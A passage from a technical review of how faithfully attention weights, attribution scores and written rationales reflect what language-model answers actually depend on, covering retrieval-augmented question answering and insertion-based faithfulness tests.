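| bAbI, three facts | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 62% |

A τ of 0.20 means that attention and gradients agree on the order of about 60% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement is much higher in the averaging model, which computes each word's vector without reference to the other words. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network causes the low agreement, because the vector at one word's position also carries information from the rest of the text, as it does in a transformer's later layers. Switching to the averaging model doesn't solve the problem, though, because it was markedly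 worse at answering questions.

Two further experiments changed the attention weights but not the words. In the first, the researchers shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output, which was often small even when one word had originally held most of the attention. In the second, they searched for weights as different as possible from the model's own that changed the output by no more than 0.01 for classification or 0.05 for question answering. The weights they found were often almost as different as possible. In one negative film review, the model's attention focused on "waste", but alternative weights that focused on "was" gave the same prediction. Diabetes diagnoses from hospital notes were an exception. A few words in these notes are strong evidence of the disease, and moving attention away from them did change positive predictions.

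The correlation test shows that the scores disagree, but it cannot identify which is wrong. Jain and Wallace do not treat gradients or deletion as the truth. They also concede that the ranking of the many irrelevant words in a long text is noise, and that attention might still agree with the other scores on the few words that matter most. They argue against the noise explanation by pointing out that gradients and deletion agree with each other considerably better than either does with attention. The alternative weights show that different heatmaps can be compatible with the same prediction, which is weaker than showing that the model's own weights played no part in it.

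Wiegreffe and Pinter developed this point in their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). A model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so weights found by a separate search for each example may be ones that no trained model would produce. As a harder test, they trained whole adversarial models to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. This worked, but the attention differed less from the original than the separate searches had suggested it could. They also gave fixed attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. Weights from the normally trained model helped this network more than equal weights did, and weights from the adversarial models helped less. On some datasets, a model with equal weights on every word was about as accurate as one with learned attention,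 so experiments on those datasets provide little evidence about attention either way.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments covered text classification but not the question-answering datasets. They give good reason to think that trained attention weights carry information about which words matter for a task. They do not refute the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace found, which bear on whether a particular answer depended on a particular word. Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that a prediction can have several acceptable explanations. This is reasonable if an explanation only has to be plausible, but it is less helpful to a user who wants to know which passage to check.

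### Passage scores from attention

The evidence for attention is better for passages, which are larger units. Izacard and Grave averaged the reader's attention scores from before the softmax to get one score per passage, then used these scores to select passages. Their reader scored 48.2 on exact match, the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, when it received 100 passages from a retriever. It scored 42.9 with only the retriever's top 10, and 46.8 with the 10 passages that its own attention ranked highest, a loss of 1.4 points instead of 5.3.

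This resembles a sufficiency test, since the experimenters kept the highest-scoring passages and removed the rest. But they counted how many answers were correct, not how many stayed the same, and a reader model can reach the same correct answer from a different passage. They did not run the complementary test of deleting the top 10 passages and keeping the other 90. The attention score also had an advantage over the retriever, because the reader model had already processed all 100 passages together with the question.

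That advantage is the reason to train a retriever on the score. Attention cannot rank millions of passages directly, because the reader would have to process each of them for every question. Izacard and Grave instead apply a softmax to the scores of the 100 passages, so that they sum to 1, and do the same with the retriever's scores. They train the retriever to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions. The improved retriever finds new passages, a new reader trains on them, and the cycle repeats. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, two rounds starting from keyword search raised the share of questions with a correct answer somewhere in the top 20 passages from 59.3% to 80.4%, without any passages labelled as relevant.

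The method fails if the reader is poor. Li, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Unveiling the Magic*, repeated it with Falcon-1b, a decoder-only model of about one billion parameters. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector, which corrects for words that have a high weight but contribute almost nothing. They measured the hit rate, based on whether the top five passages contained a correct answer. On Natural Questions, the untrained retriever had a hit rate of 0.391. The rate rose to 0.645 when the researchers trained the reader to answer questions before using its attention, but fell to 0.030 when they used the off-the-shelf reader and trained both modules together.

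The failed system still answered 27% of the questions correctly, although its passages hardly ever contained the answer. Most of those answers must have come from what the reader had learned in its original training. Yet its attention weights still ranked the passages, because a softmax assigns weights whether or not any passage is relevant. An explanation module given these weights would have named a "most important" passage even for answers that did not depend on any passage. In the successful runs, words similar to the answer received more attention, and Li and colleagues propose this as a sign that the attention is fit to train on.

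*Retrieval from Within* (Hoffer, Blau and colleagues, 2026) uses an encoder-decoder model's own attention to find passages, instead of a separate retriever. In the system, called INTRA, the encoder processes every passage in advance. Given a question and ten passages from keyword search, the decoder produces attention queries, which the system compares with the stored vectors of all 759,000 passages. The model stays frozen, and the researchers train only about 164,000 parameters that shape the queries, using passages labelled as evidence. On HotpotQA, whose questions require two passages, INTRA found both in its top five for 70.1% of questions, compared with 54.8% for the best competing retriever. It had no such lead on Natural Questions.

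Hoffer and colleagues then directly tested how much the model depended on each passage. They gave it 20 passages for each of 7,384 HotpotQA questions, deleted the passages one at a time, and measured the effect on the correct answer.

| Rank of deleted passage | Labelled as evidence | Fall in exact match (points) | Fall in log-probability of correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 7.2 | 1.43 |
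| 2 | 40% | 5.7 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 20% | 1.3 | 0.41 |
| 4–5 | 8% | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| 6–10 | 3% | −0.5 | 0.07 |
| 11–20 | 1% | −0.1 | 0.04 |

A fall of 1.43 in the natural logarithm divides the probability by about 4.2, so on average the top-ranked passage matters a good deal, and those below fifth place hardly matter. The selection test lacked this kind of evidence. The cause of the pattern is less clear. Among passages labelled as evidence, deleting one at rank 1 lowered the log probability by 2.06, and deleting one at ranks 11 to 20 lowered it by 3.54. These two results are evidence against Hoffer and colleagues' conclusion that the decoder relies less on evidence that INTRA ranks lower. The share of labelled passages accounts for nearly all of the last column. Multiplying that share by the fall for labelled passages gives 0.72 × 2.06 = 1.48 at rank 1, close to the observed 1.43, and 0.01 × 3.54,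 or about 0.04, at ranks 11 to 20.

So the score is useful for finding relevant passages, and the answer tends to depend on relevant passages, but the score does not rank them by how much the answer depends on each. When INTRA had retrieved both evidence passages, the higher-ranked one was the more important in only 47.3% of cases, no better than guessing.

Deleting each of the two passages also had very different effects. A question might ask which river runs through the home town of a certain club. A "bridge" passage names the town, and a second passage names the river. Deleting the passage with the answer lowered the log-probability by 6.05, while deleting the bridge lowered it by 0.16. The documents would support a rationale that gives both steps, but the answer might hardly depend on the first step.

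### Learning from removals which heads to use

Researchers can use removal to compute attribution scores as well as to test them. ContextCite, a method that Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues published in 2024, does this for one answer at a time. It divides the supplied text into sources, such as sentences, and removes each source with a probability of one half. The language model then computes the probability of its original answer given the remaining text. After repeating this at least 32 times with new random removals, ContextCite fits a linear model that predicts the answer's probability from which sources were present. Each source's coefficient is its attribution score.

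Suppose the probability of "Ankara" is 0.90 with both the club passage and the Santiago passage, 0.88 with only the club passage, 0.12 with only the Santiago passage, and 0.10 with neither. ContextCite works with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which here are about 2.2, 2.0, −2.0 and −2.2. All four values can be reproduced by starting at −2.2 and adding a score of 4.2 when the club passage is present and 0.2 when the Santiago passage is present. ContextCite also uses a penalty that pushes small scores to zero, which lets it work with fewer removals than there are sources.

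The drawback is the cost, since every new answer needs its own set of removals. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, introduced AT2 to avoid this. They treat the attention of each head as a separate clue and learn from removals how far to rely on it:

score of source i = θ₁a₁(i) + θ₂a₂(i) + … + θₙaₙ(i)

Here aₕ(i) is the attention of head h to source i, summed over the words of the source and averaged over the words of the answer, and θₕ is the learned weight of that head.

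Suppose a model has two attention heads. The first gives the club passage 0.6 and the Santiago passage 0.1, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.7. Plain averaging puts the Santiago passage ahead, with 0.40 against 0.35. If the first head's scores predicted the effects of earlier removals and the second's mostly didn't, AT2 might weight the heads 0.9 and 0.1. The club passage then scores 0.55 and the Santiago passage 0.16.

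To learn the weights for a model, AT2 uses 2,000 training examples with 32 random removals each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. It removes a source by blocking attention to the source's words in every layer. After training, AT2 can score the sources for a new answer without removing any. Computing the scores took less than half the time of a single run, even when the software had not stored the attention weights and had to recompute them. Methods that remove sources anew for each answer needed at least 32 runs per answer for similar quality, so AT2 takes less computation overall after roughly 2,000 answers.

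Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with four datasets covering question answering and news summaries. They measured how far the answer's log-probability fell after removing the five highest-scoring sources, which is a form of comprehensiveness, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. On both measures, AT2 beat averaged attention and gradients, and it performed about as well as ContextCite with many removals per answer. Averaged attention did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini, where AT2 still worked. Head weights learned from a general set of instructions did about as well as weights learned on the task itself.

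These results change the 2019 dispute by showing that attention weights can predict dependence quite well once someone has used removals to identify the reliable heads. There seems to be no quicker way to find these heads, since they were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread throughout Llama-3.1-8B. An explanation module that receives averaged attention therefore gets a much less informative signal than the model could supply.

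AT2 adds up separate contributions, so it misses cases where two sources matter only in combination. The model also uses attention for all the words it is considering. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model probably attends to evidence for both, although it will write only one.

The researchers also used the scores to shorten the input. HotpotQA supplies several passages per question, only two of which are needed. On 4,000 questions, keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest improved the answers more than selecting them with averaged attention or with 32 fresh removals. This improvement is weaker evidence about dependence than the removal tests. A passage that misleads the model into a wrong answer also has a strong influence, so AT2 would rightly give it a high score and keep it.

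ExpNet, a small network presented in *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026), starts from almost the same clues but learns to reproduce highlights made by people or, for part of the training data, by the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each word, it receives 24 numbers, which give the attention in both directions between that word and the position from which BERT classifies the text, for each of 12 heads. It trains on two classification tasks and is tested on a third. Its agreement with human highlights, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.398 for the sentiment of film reviews, 0.473 for hate speech and 0.468 for grammatical errors. The best of thirteen other methods reached 0.350, 0.396 and 0.356, respectively. These scores measure plausibility. If BERT classified a review by an irrelevant word, this training would still push the network towards highlighting the words that a person would have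 chosen.

### Agreement between retriever and generator

Many systems display the retriever's scores next to the answer, and a user may well assume that the answer depended on the top-scoring passage. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, measured how often this assumption is wrong. They gave ten passages per question to three generators, the language models that write the answers: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. To find out which passages each answer depended on, they estimated Shapley values. A passage's Shapley value is the average change in the answer's probability from adding that passage to each possible combination of the others.

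A "wasted retrieval" occurs when the retriever's first choice is not among the passages that mattered most to the generator, and a "noise distraction" occurs when the generator's most important passage is not among the retriever's top choices. With the cut-off at three passages, wasted retrieval ranged from 16.0% to 77.5% of questions and noise distraction from 15.0% to 83.0%. If the two rankings were unrelated, both rates would be around 70%. On PopQA, a set of questions about single facts, Llama and Qwen were at or above that level with both retrievers, while Gemma was at about 40% or below. On QAMPARI, whose questions have several answers in different passages, Gemma was the worst of the three, so no generator's ranking reliably matched its retriever's.

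The researchers also propose a single measure of agreement, called WARG. It counts a passage as used if its share of the total influence is more than 1.5 times an equal share. It then takes the average retriever score of the used passages, subtracts that of the unused ones, and divides by the largest difference possible for that number of passages. Suppose five passages have retriever scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the generator used only one. WARG is 1 if that was the first passage, 0 if it was the third and −1 if it was the last. Responses that contained a correct answer had high WARG scores more than twice as often as low ones on PopQA, and more than four times as often on QAMPARI.

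Randl and colleagues warn against treating a high WARG as proof of a correct answer. A low WARG is not always a fault either, because a generator should ignore the first passage if it is irrelevant. In the worst combinations of retriever and generator, a rationale based on the retriever's score could cite the wrong passage for most questions.

### Unusual inputs and redundant evidence

All these tests treat removal as the standard, but removal has its own faults. One of the usual complaints Mihaila lists is that deleting words produces text unlike anything in the model's training. A model given the broken sentence "The club has its headquarters in" may change its answer because the input is strange, not because it has lost evidence. Wiegreffe and Pinter make much the same complaint about artificial attention weights.

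How serious this problem is depends on the unit removed. A prompt with nine passages instead of ten looks ordinary, so the passage-level results of Hoffer and colleagues and of Randl and colleagues suffer less from it than tests on single words. Comparing with random deletions also helps, because they produce broken text too. Retraining the model on shortened inputs, as Majumder and colleagues did with RExC, makes such inputs familiar, but the experiment then tests a different model. AT2 is both trained on removals and evaluated with them, so any distortion they introduce could pass from the training into the test unnoticed.

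Redundancy is harder to deal with. When two passages both put the club in Ankara, a test that deletes one passage at a time gives both a score of zero. Random removal does better, giving each passage a score of 0.5, which equals its Shapley value. The score is the difference between how often the answer is "Ankara" when the passage is present, which is always, and when it is absent, which is the half of cases where the other passage remains. But with five copies, the other four are all missing in only one case out of 16, so random removal gives each copy a score of about 0.06, against a Shapley value of 0.2. Retrieval makes such duplicates likely because it selects passages for their similarity to the same question, and Randl and colleagues note that their passages often overlapped.

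The model's memory can also duplicate the information in a passage, as with the true passage about Newport, and the experimenter cannot delete that memory. Planting a false fact in a single passage avoids this problem.

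## Tests in which the source of the answer is known

A planted false fact also lets researchers check a highlight without removing any text. If the model answers "Ankara", a good highlight should mark the passage that places the club there. Sun and colleagues built an evaluation framework on this idea. They released it as a preprint in October 2025 and published it in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in 2026. They object to removal tests because removing text creates unnatural inputs and because the tests have no known correct explanation to compare a highlight with.

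### Four kinds of prompt

The researchers first ask each model the question without any passages and record its answer. They keep only questions whose planted passages contradict that answer and then build four kinds of prompt. Every passage contains a possible answer.

| Scenario | Passages for the Newport County question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | Club in Ankara | Newport (memory), Ankara |
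| Irrelevant | World Wrestling Entertainment in Santiago | Newport (memory), Santiago |
| Double-Conflicting | Club in Ankara; club in Calgary | Ankara, Calgary |
| Mixed | World Wrestling Entertainment in Santiago; club in Ankara | Santiago, Ankara |

In tests with one passage, researchers sort the questions by whether the model answered from the passage or from memory. In tests with two, they sort the questions by which passage supplied the answer. They also swap the order of the passages to separate the effect of a passage's position from that of its content.

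The football-club example has a flaw. The Ankara passage describes the club as "based in Newport, Wales", and the club's name also contains "Newport", so a model could have copied that answer instead of remembering it. The researchers say they drop passages that reveal the remembered answer, but this one remained. The answer "Ankara" is not ambiguous in this way.

The questions come from four datasets. World Capital and CounterFact have one-sentence passages, such as "The capital of Algeria is Sukhumi." ConflictQA and Fakepedia, the source of the football-club question, have whole paragraphs. The five models are GPT2-XL, two sizes of Pythia and two sizes of Qwen2.5, all open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

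### Three measures

The rank margin measures whether a highlight ranks words from the right passage above words from the other. Among the five highest-scoring words in the prompt, it is the average rank of those from the other passage minus the average rank of those from the right one. Suppose the model answers "Ankara", and the top five words are three from the Ankara passage, at ranks 1, 2 and 4, and two from the Calgary passage, at ranks 3 and 5. The averages are 2.33 and 4, so the margin is 4 − 2.33 = 1.67. If the model had answered "Calgary" with the same highlight, the margin would be −1.67.

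A prompt with one passage has no second passage to compare it with, so the researchers compare groups of questions. If the passage's words have an average rank of 3.4 on questions the model answered from memory and 2.9 on questions it answered from the passage, the group margin is 0.5. They also calculate this margin for prompts with two passages.

The next measure is how well the highlight predicts the model's source. The predictor receives only the five highest scores in each passage, not the words. Sun and colleagues report what share of the uncertainty about the source these scores remove. As a check, they train a small classifier on the scores and count the bits it needs to encode the sources, a measure that penalises overfitting.

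The last measure is the reciprocal rank of the answer word. If "Ankara" ranks third in the highlight, the reciprocal rank is 1/3. The average over many questions is the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR.

### The four highlighting methods

Feature ablation replaces one word at a time with a meaningless padding token and records how far the answer's raw score falls. Integrated gradients starts from a prompt made entirely of padding, moves towards the real prompt in ten steps, and adds up how strongly the answer's score responds to each word at each step.

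The attention method's highlight is the attention weights of a single head, the one in the last layer that contributes most to the answer's score.

MechLight, which Sun and colleagues developed for this study, also displays the attention weights of one head, but it searches every layer and compares the answer with its rival:

head score = contribution to the given answer − contribution to the rival answer

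Suppose one attention head adds 2.0 to the raw score of "Ankara" and 1.8 to that of "Newport", while a second head adds 1.5 and 0.1. The first head adds more to "Ankara", but it raises both scores almost equally. MechLight selects the second head because its head score is 1.4 (1.5 − 0.1), compared with 0.2 (2.0 − 1.8) for the first.

### Results with one and two passages

| Method | Uncertainty removed, one conflicting passage | Uncertainty removed, two passages | MRR, one conflicting passage | MRR, two passages |
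|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 19.8% | 17.9% | 0.175 | not reported |
| Integrated gradients | about 9% | not reported | 0.310 | 0.436 |
| Attention | about 9% | not reported | 0.147 | 0.162 |
| MechLight | 16.5% | 24.9% | 0.345 | 0.526 |

In the Conflicting scenario, feature ablation was usually best for predicting whether the model had used the passage, but its results varied most between models and datasets. MechLight was second best. All methods predicted better in the Irrelevant scenario, where MechLight overtook feature ablation. With two passages, MechLight was the best overall in both scenarios, and the group margins of integrated gradients and attention were mostly close to zero. Swapping the passages did not change the ranking of the methods.

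The percentages are better for ranking the methods than for measuring the size of each reduction. Sun and colleagues estimate them by comparing each question with the five questions whose scores are most similar. Five neighbours cannot split evenly between two sources, so even random scores would give a reduction of about 17% if both sources were equally common. The 9% for attention is below that level. The classifier check gives much the same ranking.

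Integrated gradients is good at finding the answer word but poor at indicating where the answer came from. Both can be true because the researchers calculate MRR only for questions that the model answered from a passage. MRR therefore does not penalize a method that ranks "Ankara" highly even when the model answered "Newport". Short prompts also inflate MRR. A World Capital prompt has about 14 words, including the question, and ranking them at random gives an expected reciprocal rank of 0.23.

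MechLight has an advantage over the other methods because it receives the rival answer. MechLight picks a head that promotes the passage's answer when the model answered from the passage, and one that promotes the remembered answer when the model answered from memory. The scores may therefore differ between the two groups partly because they come from different heads. Someone who knows both candidate answers can already tell the source by checking which one the model gave. MechLight can add the location of the evidence within the passage, so its MRR is more informative than its success at predicting the source.

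### Length and position

All the methods did worse on the longer passages. On ConflictQA, none of them reliably placed the answer word among the top ten. The paper gives average passage lengths of 38 for World Capital and 705 for Fakepedia without a unit, but these are evidently character counts, since "The capital of Afghanistan is Valletta." has 39 characters. The "long" passages are therefore only a little over 100 words, about the size of a single retrieved passage in many systems.

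Some of the decline occurs because an answer word competes with more words in a paragraph than in a sentence. The datasets also differ in variety, since World Capital repeats one sentence pattern while Fakepedia covers 45 kinds of fact. The researchers did not lengthen the same passages to isolate the effect of length. Feature ablation may also work less well when a paragraph refers to the planted fact more than once, because the mentions are redundant.

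When a prompt has two long passages, every method tends to rank the passage in one position higher. Feature ablation and integrated gradients tend to favor the later passage, which is nearer the question, while attention and MechLight tend to favor the earlier one. These patterns remain after the passages swap places, so they do not come from the content. The opposite patterns appear on the same models and prompts, so they cannot both simply reflect how the models work.

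Invented numbers show how a method can have positive group margins and still mislead a user about a particular answer. Suppose the words of each passage have these average ranks:

| | Model answered from earlier passage | Model answered from later passage |
|---|---|---|
| Words of earlier passage | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Words of later passage | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Each passage scores slightly higher when the model used it, so the group margins are positive (2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4 and 4.3 − 4.0 = 0.3). But when the answer came from the later passage, the earlier one still scores higher, for a margin of 2.4 − 4.0 = −1.6. A user who sees one highlight at a time would pick the wrong passage in that case. On long passages, MechLight's group margins were likewise consistently positive, but its margins within single prompts were negative when the answer came from the later passage.

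Position also affects highlights in other tasks. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) measured how far attribution methods favour certain positions and words. They tested two transformers on an artificial classification task and on detecting causal relations in natural text. The model with more of one bias had less of the other, so choosing a model with little position bias may introduce a bias towards particular words.

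### Why attention can do well in removal tests

The poor results for attention seem to conflict with removal tests. In the 2024 diagnostic study, which is also a chapter of Sun's doctoral thesis, attention produced the most comprehensive single-word highlights for BERT, although Shapley values did so for BART. Those models classified pairs of texts, so the difference in task could explain the conflict. However, Sun and colleagues also ran removal tests on two of their question-answering models. The table shows comprehensiveness with one conflicting passage, measured by the fall in the answer's log-probability. Only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

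| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, World Capital | Qwen2.5-7B, Fakepedia | Pythia-6.9B, World Capital | Pythia-6.9B, Fakepedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 127.9 | 849.1 | 96.4 | 614.1 |
| Feature ablation | 122.7 | 843.7 | 113.6 | 815.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 118.0 | 834.6 | 114.5 | 811.1 |
| MechLight | 119.3 | 819.0 | 104.2 | 691.1 |

Attention scores highest on comprehensiveness for Qwen2.5-7B and lowest for Pythia-6.9B. So whether attention highlights are comparatively faithful depends on the model, even when the questions are the same. MechLight, the best method overall at indicating the source, ranks third or fourth on comprehensiveness in every column, and also in the corresponding tests with two passages. It does better on sufficiency, with the best score in four of eight comparisons. Both kinds of test use the same questions here, so a difference in task cannot explain the disagreement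 between them.

The choice of head does not explain it either, because the attention highlights in both studies come from the most important head in the last layer. The choice of head may well explain why MechLight beats plain attention in the known-source tests, since both methods display the weights of a single head. This fits the AT2 result that attention becomes informative once one knows which heads to use. But MechLight also differs from plain attention by searching all layers and using the rival answer, and no experiment separates the effects of these two differences. Sun also cautions that a single head may miss much of the information behind a decision.

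The measures themselves are the most likely explanation. Suppose a highlight marks "headquartered" in the question and "headquarters" in both passages. Masking those words may make the answer far less likely, which gives the highlight a high comprehensiveness score. But the model needs them whether it answers "Ankara" or "Calgary", so they do not show which passage it used.

A case study suggests that this happens in practice. Sun and colleagues examined 50 failures from each dataset in which the model had copied its answer from the passage but the answer was not among the top five words. In about half of the World Capital and ConflictQA failures, and about a quarter of those from the other datasets, the highlight concentrated on the question. About a third of the failures on short passages involved punctuation or words such as "The". In roughly half of the ConflictQA failures, the highlight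 marked words near the answer, such as "Veteran producer and studio head" before the name Dore Schary. Some of these neighbouring words may have influenced the model, so the rank of the answer word is an incomplete measure of dependence.

Known-source tests are more relevant than comprehensiveness for a module that has to identify the passage an answer came from. Finding out whether the other highlighted words affected the answer still requires a removal test.

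### When the passage repeats what the model knows

The framework covers only questions with a short factual answer that appears in the passage. If the answer has several tokens, the methods explain only the first token. No question requires the model to combine two passages, and nobody has shown that the results carry over to larger models or to models trained to follow instructions. The passage also always conflicts with the model's memory by design, whereas retrieved passages often repeat information the model learned in training.

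In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) fine-tuned three models on a collection of cybersecurity documents. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with six pieces of text, three from those documents and three from documents not used in the fine-tuning. They used the scores of four attribution methods, including ContextCite, to label each piece as familiar or new. No method got more than 52% of the labels right, compared with 50% for guessing.

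This result is less damaging to the scores than it looks, because for this test Trinh and colleagues kept only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any of the text. Removing a piece of text should then make little difference, whether the piece is familiar or new, which left little effect for the scores to measure. A low score for an unneeded passage is also correct if the score measures how much the answer depends on that passage, although a user may wrongly take it to mean that the passage is irrelevant.

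Trinh and colleagues also argue that removal-based measures favour removal-based methods. For example, a test that deletes the top-ranked piece closely resembles a method that scores pieces by deleting them one at a time. This is a reason to be cautious about feature ablation's high comprehensiveness, but it can't explain attention's high comprehensiveness, because attention scores do not come from removals.

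The disputed word may be a better guide than whole passages to whether an answer came from memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) measures how often each method gives a higher score to an answer taken from the passages than to one taken from memory. Guessing would score 0.5. Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed word with and without the passages averaged 0.79. The same kind of comparison over a whole sentence reached 0.67 to 0.70, and scores for whole passages reached 0.59 to 0.67. Even the best of these methods would often be wrong about a single answer.

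## Tests of whether a written rationale matches the model's behaviour

The tests described so far check numbers assigned to words or passages. To test a written rationale, researchers change the input and check whether the rationale and the answer change together.

### Inserting a word

If inserting one word changes a model's answer, a faithful rationale for the new answer should mention that word. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) use this as a test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. In one of their examples, the model is given a description of a man in a black suit and correctly answers that it neither implies nor contradicts the sentence "A tall person in a suit". When the researchers insert "blue" before "suit", the answer changes to "contradiction", but the model's rationale, "A man is not a tall person", doesn't mention "blue".

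The experiments used versions of T5-base, a small transformer, on three tasks: inference between sentences, answering commonsense questions, and picking which of two sentences defies common sense. Some of the inserted words were random adjectives and adverbs, and others came from an editor, a second model trained to write insertions that change the answer. Each method tried up to 16 insertions per case.

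The results come as two figures. The first is the share of rationales that omit the inserted text among cases where the answer changed. The second is the share among all cases, which equals the first figure multiplied by the share of answers that changed. These are the results for one model on inference between sentences:

| Inserted words | Answers changed | Unfaithful, among changed answers | Unfaithful, among all cases |
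|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.85% | 60.39% | 23.46% |
| From the editor | 56.70% | 46.12% | 26.15% |

When a random word changed the answer, the rationale was more likely to omit it. The figure in the last column is still slightly lower for random words, which makes the rationales look more faithful, but only because random words changed fewer answers. The same thing can happen when researchers compare two models. Suppose both models' rationales omit the decisive word half the time, but insertions change 50% of the first model's answers and 20% of the second's. The share of all cases in which the inserted word changes the answer and the rationale omits it is then 25% for the first model and 10% for the second. The second model's share is lower because its answers change less often, even though its rationales are no more faithful.

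The share among all cases also grows as the researchers try more insertions. Pooling the random words with the editor's raised it to 34.63% for this model, and to 59.04% for the worst combination of model and task. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses 20 insertions per case, written by a GPT model, so its figures are not directly comparable with these.

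The test can fail a faithful rationale or pass an unfaithful one. Inserting "outside" into "Where can books be read?" changed one model's answer from "table" to "backpack", with the rationale "books are usually stored in backpacks". The test counts this rationale as unfaithful because it doesn't mention "outside". However, the new word may have led the model to rely on a link between books and backpacks, which the rationale would then report correctly. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an insertion can shift the model's focus to other words, but they assume this is rare and did not check. The test also passes any rationale that contains the inserted word, so "A blue suit is not tall" would pass.

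The researchers also tested whether the reason in a rationale is sufficient for the answer by building a new input from it. One model had to choose which of "Giraffes have long necks" and "Monkeys have long necks" defies common sense. It chose the second and explained, "Monkeys have short necks." When this rationale replaced the giraffe sentence, the model chose it as the sentence that defies common sense, contradicting its earlier answer. Between 23% and 40% of rationales failed on this task, depending on the model. On inference between sentences, at most 9.7% failed, but the researchers could build a new input for only about 40% of cases. The 9.7% figure is equivalent to a failure rate of about 24% among the cases they could test.

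### Correlating a word's effect with its mention

A system could pass the insertion test by copying the whole input into every rationale, since the copy would always include the inserted word. *The Probabilities Also Matter* proposes a correlational version that prevents this by measuring whether rationales mention influential words more often than words with little influence.

The new version also measures influence on a continuous scale. In the original test, an insertion that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% may count as decisive, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% counts as having no effect. The correlational test uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all possible answers:

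TVD = ½ (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₙ − qₙ|)

Here p and q are the probabilities before and after the insertion. If three answers go from 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10 to 0.05, 0.20 and 0.75, the distance is ½ (0.05 + 0.60 + 0.65) = 0.65.

The score is the correlation between this distance and whether the rationale mentions the inserted word. Since a word is either mentioned or not, the correlation simplifies to

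r = (average TVD of mentioned words − average TVD of omitted words) / s × √(m(1 − m))

where s is the standard deviation of all the distances and m is the share of inserted words that the rationales mention.

Suppose four insertions have distances of 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and the first two change the answer. If the rationales mention only those two, the average distance is 0.7 for mentioned words and 0.1 for omitted ones, s is 0.316 and m is 0.5, so r = 0.6/0.316 × 0.5 = 0.95. If they mention only the first and the last, both averages are 0.4 and r is 0. Rationales that copy the whole input mention all four words, so they get a perfect score of 0% unfaithful on the insertion test. But they leave no omitted words to compare with, and m(1 − m) is zero, so they get no credit from the correlation.

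The researchers tested three sizes of Llama 2, each prompted with 20 examples of questions, answers and human explanations. The table gives the results for the largest, with 70 billion parameters, when it answered first and explained afterwards.

| Task | Unfaithful, among changed answers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Commonsense questions | 24.1% | 0.083 |
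| Sentences that defy common sense | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The commonsense questions have the best result on the insertion test and the worst correlation. The human explanations for that dataset are long because they also refute the wrong options. The model imitated them by repeating much of the question, so its rationales mentioned most inserted words whether or not they mattered. The style of the examples in a prompt can therefore change a faithfulness score considerably.

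The correlation is harder to interpret than a percentage. It was 0.95 rather than 1 even in the ideal case above, and its highest possible value depends on how the distances are distributed, which can differ between tasks. Like the original test, this one inserts only single adjectives and adverbs, does not recognise synonyms, and gives full credit to a rationale that mentions the right word even if the sentence is illogical.

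### Comparing what the answer and the rationale depend on

Another test compares the parts of the input that matter for the answer with the parts that matter for the rationale. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, call this feature-importance agreement. They used a T5-base model that writes an answer and a rationale as one text. They used gradients to score each input word's influence on the answer and, separately, on the rationale. Then they masked the 10%, 20% or 30% of words with the most influence on one output, retrained the model on the masked inputs, and measured how much the other output got worse.

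Masking the words that mattered most for the rationale lowered answer accuracy more than masking random words did, but less than masking the words that mattered most for the answer. Masking the words that mattered most for the answer also lowered the quality of the rationales more than random masking did. Both results held for commonsense questions and for natural language inference. The answer and the rationale therefore drew on some of the same words. This is necessary for the rationale to be faithful but not sufficient, because two sentences can depend on the same words and make opposite claims about them.

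Wiegreffe and colleagues also added random noise to the vectors of the input words and found that answers and rationales broke down at about the same noise level. This is weaker evidence because the model was producing fragments such as "a hamburger is a hamburger" at that level, and noise that strong would probably ruin both outputs even if they depended on different words.

RExC passed both of these tests. It also passed them on two tasks with images, where Majumder and colleagues removed image regions as well as words. Ambsdorf (2022) compared the two sets of attribution scores directly in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* and got more mixed results. In that study, one module answers questions about images and another writes the explanation. The explanation module receives the answering module's internal vectors, along with the question and answer as plain text. Ambsdorf expected the explanations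 to be more faithful without the plain text, because the explanation module would then have to rely on the vectors.

Ambsdorf calculated the cosine similarity between the scores for the answer and those for the explanation, separately for words and for image regions. The similarity is rescaled so that 1 means the two sets of scores are proportional and 0.5 means they are unrelated.

| Explanation module receives | Image entailment, words | Image entailment, image | Image questions, words | Image questions, image |
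|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors, question and answer | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Vectors only | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Question and answer only | 0.45 | – | 0.60 | – |

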